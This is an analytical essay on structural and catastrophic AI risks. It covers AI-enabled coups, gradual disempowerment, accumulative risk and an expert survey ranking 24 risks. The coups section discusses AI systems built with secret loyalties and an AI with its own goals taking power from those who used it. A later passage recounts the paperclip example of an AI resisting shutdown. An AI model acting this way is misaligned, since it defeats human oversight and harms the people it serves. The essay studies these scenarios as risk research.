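*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) is about people who would take power deliberately. It starts from the fact that anyone who seizes a country normally needs help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or talk. If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is only 13%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs five people, the chance is 90%.

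The report describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others, including the armed forces, then use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. The proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

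Training matters more here than it would for an army, because copies of one AI system will probably all behave the same way. If training makes the system reliably refuse illegal orders, a plotter may find no copy willing to help, but if someone has removed that training, there may be no copy that objects.

Coups are much easier to fit into existing risk models than gradual disempowerment. They have an actor, a sequence of steps and an obvious moment of failure, much like the cyberattacks that Murray and colleagues model. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, a coup is misuse with structural causes, because it becomes possible when a few people already control the best AI. Experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put power centralization among the five most severe harms they expected from AI in the next five years.

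The leaders of a coup could also lose control to the AI they used. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to check it. A system with its own goals would then have a good opportunity to take power. If so, separate teams studying human power grabs and AI takeover would need to share their findings, even if they used different models.

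### What could stop the drift

Voting can prevent the loss of control described in *Gradual Disempowerment* only if officials and police carry out the results. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form similar to a company for AI agents, responds to the objection that such companies would grow rich and push people aside by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. AI officials that reliably obeyed the law might carry out the results of votes better than people would. If they obeyed whoever controlled them instead, elections could continue without affecting what the government does.

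*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic about handing decisions to AI. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI might increase their effective control if it truly served them. The post's guess is that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. No model or data supports that figure, but the argument behind it is reasonable, because a person who follows a doctor's good advice has not lost control in any way that matters.

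Good advice to each person may not produce a good result for everyone. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors writes that even fully loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require collective action. In the race between A and B, a loyal adviser would tell each company to release early. Advisers that could negotiate a binding agreement and verify compliance would instead help both companies reach 6. The author is unsure whether such agreements become easier or harder when all the parties get smarter together. If they become easier, Kulveit and colleagues' case would be considerably weaker.

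In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the scenario as sociology because it has only reinforcing loops, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people interpret events and respond to them, sometimes before they happen. A false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause mass protest or conflict long before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a break a social singularity. He also thinks that scenario writers extrapolate too much from current trends and should pay more attention to unique historical events. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise wanted historians and social scientists to join work on AI risk.

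Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but he doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be. People have the most influence while employers and governments still need them, so a protest movement that forms early could win lasting rights, but if it waits for mass unemployment, its strikes may do the owners almost no harm. Open conflict might speed up the process if frightened governments hand more of their security to AI.

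### Differences in degree and in kind

If gradual disempowerment only continues today's inequality of power, then studying Amazon's warehouses or the Dutch tax authority is already part of studying it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) supports this view, arguing that democratic oversight already does nothing to reverse the inequality that private economic power produces, and that expecting such oversight to control AI is delusional. That goes too far, because the Platform Work Directive gives workers rights against powerful companies, and the Dutch parents won a promise of compensation.

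Those corrections were slow and incomplete, and they depended on politicians who needed votes and a state that needed people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians and the state no longer have those needs. The bargaining example shows how this could happen gradually. A strike that costs the owners half of one per cent of their income is no longer much of a threat, though there is no particular percentage at which people's work stops mattering.

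*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a clearer line. It places effective human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People in that position could still be numerous and prosperous. Under this definition, influence can decline by degrees, but losing any way to recover it is a difference in kind. People who have little power but could still organise, strike or vote for a different government are therefore not permanently disempowered.

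The scale averages influence without showing how it is divided, so a value of 0.5 could describe a society where everyone has some say or one where half the people decide everything. A fall in the average from 0.5 to 0.2 might change very little for someone like Sandy, who has almost no say over the housing market today. An analyst who cared only about permanent loss for humanity as a whole could miss her situation entirely. So although the two subjects are continuous in their causes, that continuity doesn't provide a common severity scale.

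Measurements so far are little help in judging how close any society is to that line. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds that investment in AI is large and concentrated and that companies are adopting it faster. It also concludes that the economy is moving toward being run largely by AI agents but is not there yet.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of its four authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked at individuals instead. It used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions. Some users, for instance, asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases of the most common problem, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. At a rate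 of 1 in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 severe cases a day.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated those cases more positively than average. Sharma and colleagues don't know why the rate rose, though changes in who sends feedback could be part of the reason. The positive ratings are also worrying, because a company that trains its AI on what users like may teach it to take over more of their decisions.

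But the study counts people as disempowered in a situation if they misunderstand it or if their judgements and actions don't reflect their own values, which is different from lacking political or economic power. By this definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on sincere values is not disempowered, and neither is a worker who knows exactly why a warning was unfair but can do nothing about it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment is more permanent and structural than what they measured. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while reflecting their human members' values less and less.

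None of these studies measures whether people could recover influence they had given up. A tax office could test part of this directly by switching off its AI systems for a week, under supervision, to see whether its officials can still decide cases and explain their decisions to the families affected.

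## Present harms as steps towards collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) that disinformation, surveillance, lost jobs and discrimination could together weaken societies until a shock causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Institutions break down in this scenario, whereas under gradual disempowerment they still work but no longer serve people. If she is right, even someone who cared only about humanity's survival would have a reason to study structural harms.

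### Sudden takeover and slow erosion

Writers on existential risk from AI have usually imagined a sudden event. In the best-known example, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a superintelligent AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. Because it would make fewer paperclips if switched off, the system stops people from doing so, and it takes the resources they need to live. Kasirzadeh calls the chance of such an event decisive risk. She uses the term accumulative risk for the chance that many smaller harms interact and weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do permanent damage.

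| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, none of them an existential threat alone |
| Spread | Quickly reaches almost every part of society | Moves through particular groups of connected institutions |
| Development | Accelerates in one direction | Builds up gradually, with partial recoveries |

Her argument for taking accumulative risk seriously goes roughly like this:

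1. AI systems cause many harms in different parts of society, none of which threatens civilisation by itself.
2. These parts of society depend on one another, so the harms spread and make each other worse.
3. As the harms build up, societies become less able to absorb shocks and recover from them.
4. Once this resilience falls below a critical threshold, a shock that societies would previously have survived sets off a chain of failures.
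5. The modern world is so tightly connected that the chain could reach everywhere and end in irreversible collapse.
6. The harms that people usually discuss under the heading of AI ethics can therefore help to cause an existential catastrophe, and it is a mistake to study the two separately.

The argument is based on systems analysis, which, like STPA, looks at how the parts of a system interact. A disturbance in one part spreads to others through their connections, and feedback makes it larger. In an electricity grid, for example, one power station fails, its load shifts to others, and some of those fail too. Eventually the whole system may pass a tipping point and change abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

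Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military. One of her political examples is a loop in which governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.

### From separate harms to a blackout

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a story set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms:

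- Manipulation. AI assistants and fake videos have spread so much false information that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
- Insecurity. Criminals break into homes' smart fridges and mirrors, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop more dangerous germs.
- Surveillance and loss of trust. Democracies have adopted methods they once associated with dictatorships, and people behave as if someone is always watching.
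- Economic instability. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and financial systems.
- Rights violations. AI systems enable discriminatory profiling, and people keep unpopular opinions to themselves.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the unusual conditions. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

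The story makes the hypothesis easier to imagine but is a poor test of it. Premise 4 is about a shock that a healthy society would survive, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents might devastate even a healthy society. A better test would compare the effects of the same attack in two worlds, one with the earlier harms and one without them.

Discrimination also has little effect on the plot. Kasirzadeh includes rights violations among the causes of the breakdown, but the blackouts, the crash and the riots could all happen without discriminatory profiling. So the story gives people who worry about collapse a much better reason to fight cybercrime than bias.

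### An earlier and a later version

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already tried to connect present harms with existential risk, but with a less ambitious claim. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it is not one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

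On this view, AI can contribute to collapse just by making a known danger worse. For instance, social media algorithms may spread false claims about vaccines, and people who believe them may ignore health advice in a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of such pathways from AI, through power relations, cybersecurity and social media, to sources of existential risk. In the diagram, tension between states affects five of the six sources, while the relation between states and their citizens affects only one, a permanent repressive regime.

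They suggested that research on tension between states might therefore be especially important, but called such deductions "speculative at best". The caution is justified, because an arrow in the diagram doesn't show how large the effect is. The diagram also doesn't show discrimination separately, though they did not intend it to be complete.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the later argument into three claims. AI will cause several different harms, these will be much worse together than the sum of their separate effects, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact in this way. Bales's main addition is a general reason to expect the interaction, which is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. This could happen in four ways:

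- Inequality and unemployment may cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies may use up money, staff and people's willingness to help. COVID-19, for example, left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people may be able to avoid the damage, for instance by using private hospitals, and so have less reason to stop it.
- Disinformation may prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

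Bales also considers catastrophes other than collapse, namely extreme concentration of power and a world in which competing AI systems make most of the important decisions. A society in the middle of several crises would also be easier for an AI system to take over, so accumulative risk could increase decisive risk.

Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate. He compares the paper to the work of NASA engineers who list the ways a space mission could fail without arguing that it will. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong and mostly leaves out AI's benefits and helpful interactions, such as a dramatic accident that might lead to careful regulation and so prevent other harms. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

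### When one harm disables the response to another

A calculation with invented numbers shows why interaction matters so much to these arguments. In the example, AI-assisted hackers have a 10% chance each year of blacking out an entire country, and the country collapses if the emergency response fails, which happens 2% of the time. Disinformation has a 0.2% chance each year of causing collapse by itself, through a disputed election that turns into a civil war.

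| | Harms independent | Disinformation also disrupts the emergency response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a national blackout | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the response fails | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of collapse after a blackout | 0.2% | 3% |
| Chance of collapse through civil war | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Total chance of collapse in a year | 0.4% | 3.2% |

In the second column, people no longer believe official instructions about where to find water or when to stay at home, so the response fails much more often. Neither harm has become more common, but the yearly chance of collapse is eight times as high. Over 20 years, the chance is about 48%, compared with 8% if the harms are independent. Two teams that each studied one harm and added up their results would miss most of the risk.

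An event tree can represent this interaction, just as it can allow for a flood that disables both the mains supply and the diesel generator. In that sense, accumulative risk doesn't need new mathematics. The difficulty is the number of links, because the five groups of harms in Kasirzadeh's story have 20 possible one-way effects on each other. Some of those effects may also change over time.

The result also depends almost entirely on how much disinformation raises the chance that an emergency response fails. If it raised that chance from 2% to only 3%, the yearly chance of collapse would be 0.5%, hardly more than if the harms were independent. Someone would have to measure that effect to know which case is closer to the truth.

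### Evidence for the links

The first premise has plenty of support, including the Dutch benefits affair, but support for the second is uneven. Kasirzadeh's best examples of spreading failure are electricity grids and automated trading, where disturbances spread through physical or software connections. Discrimination can weaken an emergency response only through people's decisions, which are harder to predict. She acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these feedback loops and check them against historical data.

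The Dutch affair is a small real-world test of the third premise. The government resigned over it during a pandemic, but the state kept functioning. Perhaps the affair also left people less willing to trust officials in the next emergency, which is the kind of hidden damage Kasirzadeh has in mind. A single case from a stable, wealthy country can't confirm or refute the premise.

Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh's account, like that of gradual disempowerment, for leaving out resistance. In her surveillance loop, for instance, resistance only leads to more surveillance. He points out that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised opposition, from the textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to develop differently, which makes a simultaneous worldwide breakdown less likely. The European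 Union, for example, may cope better with job losses than the United States because it has stronger social protection.

Jedlička slightly exaggerates when he says that her feedback loops only make things worse, since her diagram allows for temporary recoveries. But she doesn't explain why those recoveries would always be too weak.

The fifth premise is probably the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the world is now far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. Connections also helped the recovery, because countries shared data about the virus and bought vaccines from one another.

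Much of the argument would apply equally well to problems unrelated to AI. The housing shortage that left Sandy facing homelessness, for example, may cause people who can't afford a home to lose faith in the government and turn to extremist parties. It may also hurt the economy because workers can't move to where the jobs are, and the next shock may then do more damage. Kasirzadeh could reply that AI is different because it affects so many parts of society at once. That is a reason to look for more interactions, but it doesn't show how strong they are.

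She could also accept that the housing shortage contributes to existential risk. Ord's definition seems to allow this, since it sets no minimum for how much a risk factor must raise the chance of catastrophe. But then nearly every serious social problem is a risk factor, and calling something a risk factor doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Tipping points and stress tests

The argument depends on a critical threshold, but Kasirzadeh leaves locating it to other work. In her diagram, the threshold is a line across a unitless severity scale from 0 to 100. She suggests that researchers could look for it using past trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring.

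Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers a more concrete model in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. The paper responds to three philosophers who listed ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one of these, AI never becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Vredenburgh points out that accumulative risk would remain even then, because it comes from using ordinary AI in many connected institutions.

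An accident might also frighten people into banning dangerous AI, as a nuclear accident might turn them against reactors. Vredenburgh doubts that accidents would give enough warning of accumulative risk, and compares this risk to that of a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early problems didn't lead to stricter rules. The system seemed healthy until reserves were so low that it could no longer cope with a shock.

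Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have used stress tests much more, to estimate whether a bank could pay what it owes after a shock such as a sudden fall in house prices. Vredenburgh would like researchers to develop ways of measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI. This is harder than testing a bank, which fails if it cannot pay what it owes, because there is no equally clear definition of failure for a whole society.

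Analysts could still set thresholds for parts of a society. A hospital can find out how many days it can run without mains electricity, and a city can rehearse an evacuation and count how many people follow instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists agreed procedures for responding to cyberattacks as one way to build resilience against AI, but calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

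A regulator that judges one decision at a time can also miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new use of AI adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of collapse, and the regulator forbids any use with a chance above 1 in 1,000. Every use is allowed, but after 10,000 of them the total chance of collapse is nearly 10%, even if the uses don't interact.

Vredenburgh describes this as a problem for the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that governments should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. It is unclear from the principle whether governments should apply it to each decision or to all of them together, and the answer may depend on how far ahead politicians are willing to look.

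For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Her main criticism is that people who assess social harms and people who assess catastrophes now work separately, so nobody is responsible for noticing how the harms interact. Sharing data would address this without requiring both groups to use the same tools or severity scale.

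### Harms that would never lead to collapse

Kasirzadeh accepts that some harms will never threaten civilisation, and she chose the harms in her story for their possible effect on whole systems. Suppose faulty software at a benefits office cuts off payments to 500 people with a rare disability. They are too few to disturb the economy or bring down a government. If bias matters only because it may contribute to collapse, the harm to them hardly matters.

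The same mistake affecting 500,000 army veterans would seem far more urgent, partly because there are more victims, but also because veterans may be better organised and more able to cause unrest. A method that ranks victims by how much disruption they could cause will neglect the people with the least power, who are often the ones suffering structural harm. It could even count oppression as a benefit if silencing a minority made a country more stable.

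But a harm can matter both in itself and for what it leads to. An infected tooth may poison the blood, but that doesn't make the pain unimportant. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI may worsen existential risks "over and above the harms they are inflicting on present society", and Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that social harms matter only as causes of collapse. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a funder or regulator who uses their work to decide which harms deserve any attention.

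Even with this reply, it is hard to combine the two kinds of importance in one calculation. The natural formula is

total expected harm = direct harm + (increase in the chance of collapse × harm from collapse)

If a collapse would kill everyone alive, a 1-in-a-million increase in its chance adds about 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1-in-a-billion increase adds about 8. Analysts have no evidence that could establish which increase is right for a biased benefits system, yet the choice could decide whether the system's direct harm affects its ranking at all. Longtermists, who also count the loss of future generations, would calculate a much larger expected loss from the same guess.

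It seems better to report the two parts separately and treat a serious direct harm as sufficient reason to act. The law already does this in places, such as in the rights the Platform Work Directive gives couriers.

Valuing the prevention of a harm as a means is also different from using its victims as a means. Someone who fixes the benefits software to prevent collapse still helps the 500 people. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who deliberately keeps safety rules weak, hoping that an accident will win support for a ban on dangerous AI. That regulator would be using the people hurt in the accident merely as a means to protect others. Believing in accumulative risk does not justify this, but anyone who thinks that only a visible disaster will lead to reform may be tempted by it.

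Researchers can also study how harms accumulate without assuming they end in collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) discusses harms that build up through repeated use of AI. In one example, someone keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the assistant may make it harder for the person to consider any other explanation.

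Such harms are easy to overlook because no single answer looks dangerous. It is also hard to tell whether using the assistant made someone lonely or whether they turned to it because they were already lonely, and an average over all users may hide a group that is doing badly. Li and colleagues offer these mechanisms as hypotheses and note that repeated use can also help people. They recommend following users over time and deciding in advance what would count as harm.

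The same approach would suit the 500 people who lost their benefits. Researchers could follow them for several years to find out whether one wrong decision makes the next more likely. For example, someone who loses their benefits might miss a rent payment and be evicted, and the office would then send its letters to the wrong address.

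## One severity scale for 24 AI risks

A regulator who keeps a harm's direct damage separate from its contribution to collapse still has to decide which harms to address first. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland tried to produce a single ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, from discrimination to biological weapons, on the same scale. This is the clearest test so far of whether one severity scale can cover both structural and catastrophic harm. Sharing a scale does not require one regulator or one set of tools, because the experts could base their ratings on any evidence they liked.

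### How the experts rated the risks

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, so the estimates predate the AI progress of 2026. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The list of risks came from earlier work. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and sorted most of them into 24 types. Several of these types are structural harms:

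- Discrimination, meaning that AI treats people unequally because of race, gender or another sensitive characteristic.
- Power centralization, meaning that AI concentrates wealth and power in the hands of a few.
- Inequality and unemployment, which also covers worse jobs and workers' exploitative dependence on their employers.

Other types are closer to the usual catastrophes. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. A few types, such as competitive dynamics (races like the one between companies A and B) and governance failure, are causes of harm more than harms.

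Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them. They labelled about 21% "other", because the source didn't make the cause clear or because people and AI caused the harm together. Writing about AI evidently often describes harms without one clear cause.

The severity scale has five levels and covers ten areas of harm. The table shows four of them, and the other six are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, human and civil rights, and privacy.

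| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
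| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to conditions like apartheid | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study.

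They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Here are the five risks with the highest average severity:

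| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

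With mitigations, inequality and unemployment stood at 11%, almost as high as weapons and cyberattacks. Discrimination was between 5% and 10%.

The intervals show roughly how much the averages might have changed if the researchers had asked a different group of similar experts. They don't show how likely the experts are to be right. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and power centralization overlap so much that there is little reason to rank either risk above the other.

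Power centralization also came second when all the experts, not only the specialists, chose the three risks that worried them most. It appeared on 23.5% of their lists, compared with 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6% for dangerous capabilities.

Mitigations more than halved the figure for competitive dynamics but reduced the figure for power centralization by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often also in the best position to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means. The wording of the scenario may be another reason, because the researchers deliberately kept it short and each expert had to imagine the mitigations. One assumed that they would "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust cases would move slowly. An expert who imagined a strict new competition law might have given a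 much lower figure.

### When small losses add up to a catastrophe

Suppose that AI reduces the pay of 400 million workers by $250 each. The total loss is

400,000,000 × $250 = $100 billion

which reaches the catastrophic level. Because the experts had to use the highest level in any area, the money alone is enough, and nobody has to die or lose any rights. A loss of $250 could be serious for someone who earns $2,000 a year, but few people would think it as bad as a million deaths even then.

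One expert similarly objected that if a million software engineers each lost a year's salary of $100,000, that would also count as catastrophic, even though society as a whole could be flourishing. The scale has no rule for subtracting other people's gains. For the hiring tool, though, adding up everyone's gains and losses hid the harm to the disadvantaged group.

Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. A formula doctors use to estimate kidney function gives results that are too high for some groups of patients, who may then miss out on a transplant and die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. The formula causes deaths compared with a perfect test, but it may prevent some compared with no test.

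The researchers raised the threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. But the survey asked about a five-year period, and a harm that costs $20 billion a year reaches $100 billion in that time. At least one expert seems to have read the scale this way and concluded that scams and cyberattacks were already catastrophic. Other experts may have had a single disaster in mind. Raising the threshold also left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

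The lowest death toll and the lowest financial loss at each level imply a price for a death (taking "casualties" to mean deaths):

| Level | Lowest number of deaths | Lowest financial loss | Loss treated as equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

US government agencies typically value preventing a death at over $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a million deaths equal more than $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A purely financial harm therefore reaches the top of the scale much more easily than one that kills. This makes a top rating more likely for harms such as unemployment, which can spread moderate losses over very many people.

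The single scale doesn't favour every structural harm. In the Dutch benefits affair, an official committee spoke of institutional bias, which would put the unequal treatment at "substantial". If all 42,000 parents who came forward received the promised minimum of €30,000, the cost would be about €1.3 billion, which is "severe". The affair would move up a level because of the money, not the discrimination. It would share that level with disasters that kill at least 100 people, whereas Khlaaf's scale would put it below a single death.

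### Harms without a column

None of the ten areas is about control over one's own work. The closest is human and civil rights, where the lowest level covers "minor inconveniences". Two warehouses with the same injuries would probably get the same rating even if only one had a union that could negotiate the picking rate.

The experts rated a risk called loss of human agency, but some had to describe it in terms of other harms. One cited suicides among people who relied on chatbots for emotional support, and another cited financial losses of over $10,000. But someone can lose control over important decisions without dying or losing money.

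The researchers faced the same problem with the welfare of AI systems, because no column covers harm to an AI. They left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers that its low ratings do not mean it is unimportant. A similar warning would be sensible for workers' lack of control.

Power centralization does have a suitable column, since permanent authoritarian rule counts as catastrophic. But the researchers acknowledge that this might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Some experts may have been thinking of financial losses rather than dictatorship, and the published 18% doesn't separate the two. One expert justified a rating of "severe" by predicting that large AI companies would squeeze out start-ups, costing investors and creditors between $100 million and $10 billion.

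### What the averages leave out

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* also reports an average severity for each risk, calculated by multiplying each severity level's number by that level's probability and adding the results. Although this resembles a calculation of expected harm, the result is very different because each step up the scale counts as one point, however much worse the harm becomes.

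For example, suppose that one risk is certain to cause substantial harm and kill 50 people. Another has a 50% chance of doing negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing a million. The average severity is 3 in both cases:

1 × 3 = 3

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3

But the expected number of deaths is 50 for the first risk and 500,000 for the second. The survey shows a milder version of this mismatch. False information and dangerous capabilities have almost the same average (3.44 and 3.49), although the experts thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

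The highest level also has no upper limit. A disaster that kills 2 million people and one that kills everyone both score 5, so the scale cannot represent the difference that matters most to longtermists.

Looking only at the chance of catastrophe can also hide serious harm that falls short of it. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of causing substantial harm, a 30% chance of causing severe harm, and no chance of anything worse. This expert was certain of at least substantial harm, but their answer counted as zero in the headline figure. Structural harms often do most of their damage in the middle of the scale, so a fair comparison has to include the middle levels.

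It is also wrong to add the risks together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

The researchers warn against this kind of conclusion because they didn't ask for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap. If a race between companies led one of them to release an AI system early, and the system helped someone make a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and governance failure. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing catastrophe because it leads to other harms.

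### Specialists and forecasters

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so different people rated different risks, and the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Someone who chooses to specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it, and some of the experts had nominated themselves for the survey. If specialists in power centralization are more pessimistic than specialists in discrimination, the ranking will partly reflect the specialists' temperaments.

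About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and only two of the 211 whose region is listed came from Africa. The researchers did not recruit people for having suffered any of the harms, such as drivers dismissed by an app or parents wrongly accused by a tax authority. The experts may still know a lot about these harms, but the parent and the official who scored the Dutch risk model showed how much a severity rating can depend on who gives it.

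The figures are also far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, where people compete to make accurate predictions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of these. Much of the gap may come from how catastrophe is defined, because one tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, not 1 million. But earlier research has also found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes without asking both groups the same question.

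The researchers describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe and call 10% a convenient reference point. But they also say that many official guidelines would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and MIT's Sloan business school announced that AI risks were far above standard thresholds. The guidelines the paper cites are for dams. Engineers can study a particular dam to estimate how likely it is to fail and how many people would drown. The same limit is much harder to justify for a survey average that may include a loss of $250 per worker.

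The ranking at least shows that when specialists have to put structural and catastrophic risks on one scale, they place some of the structural ones near the top. This is a good reason not to treat unequal power as a minor issue that can wait until the dangerous technology is under control.

It is a poor basis for dividing up a budget, though. Apart from the problems with the scale, the researchers didn't ask how well particular measures would work or what they would cost. If a new audit rule could cheaply remove most of the bias from hiring software, it might deserve funding before an expensive project that would barely reduce a more severe risk.

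### Who gets hurt and who could prevent it

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. These are the typical median ratings for three of the groups:

| Group | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by AI who may not use it themselves | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
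| Providers of computing power and data | 2 | Comparatively low |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility.

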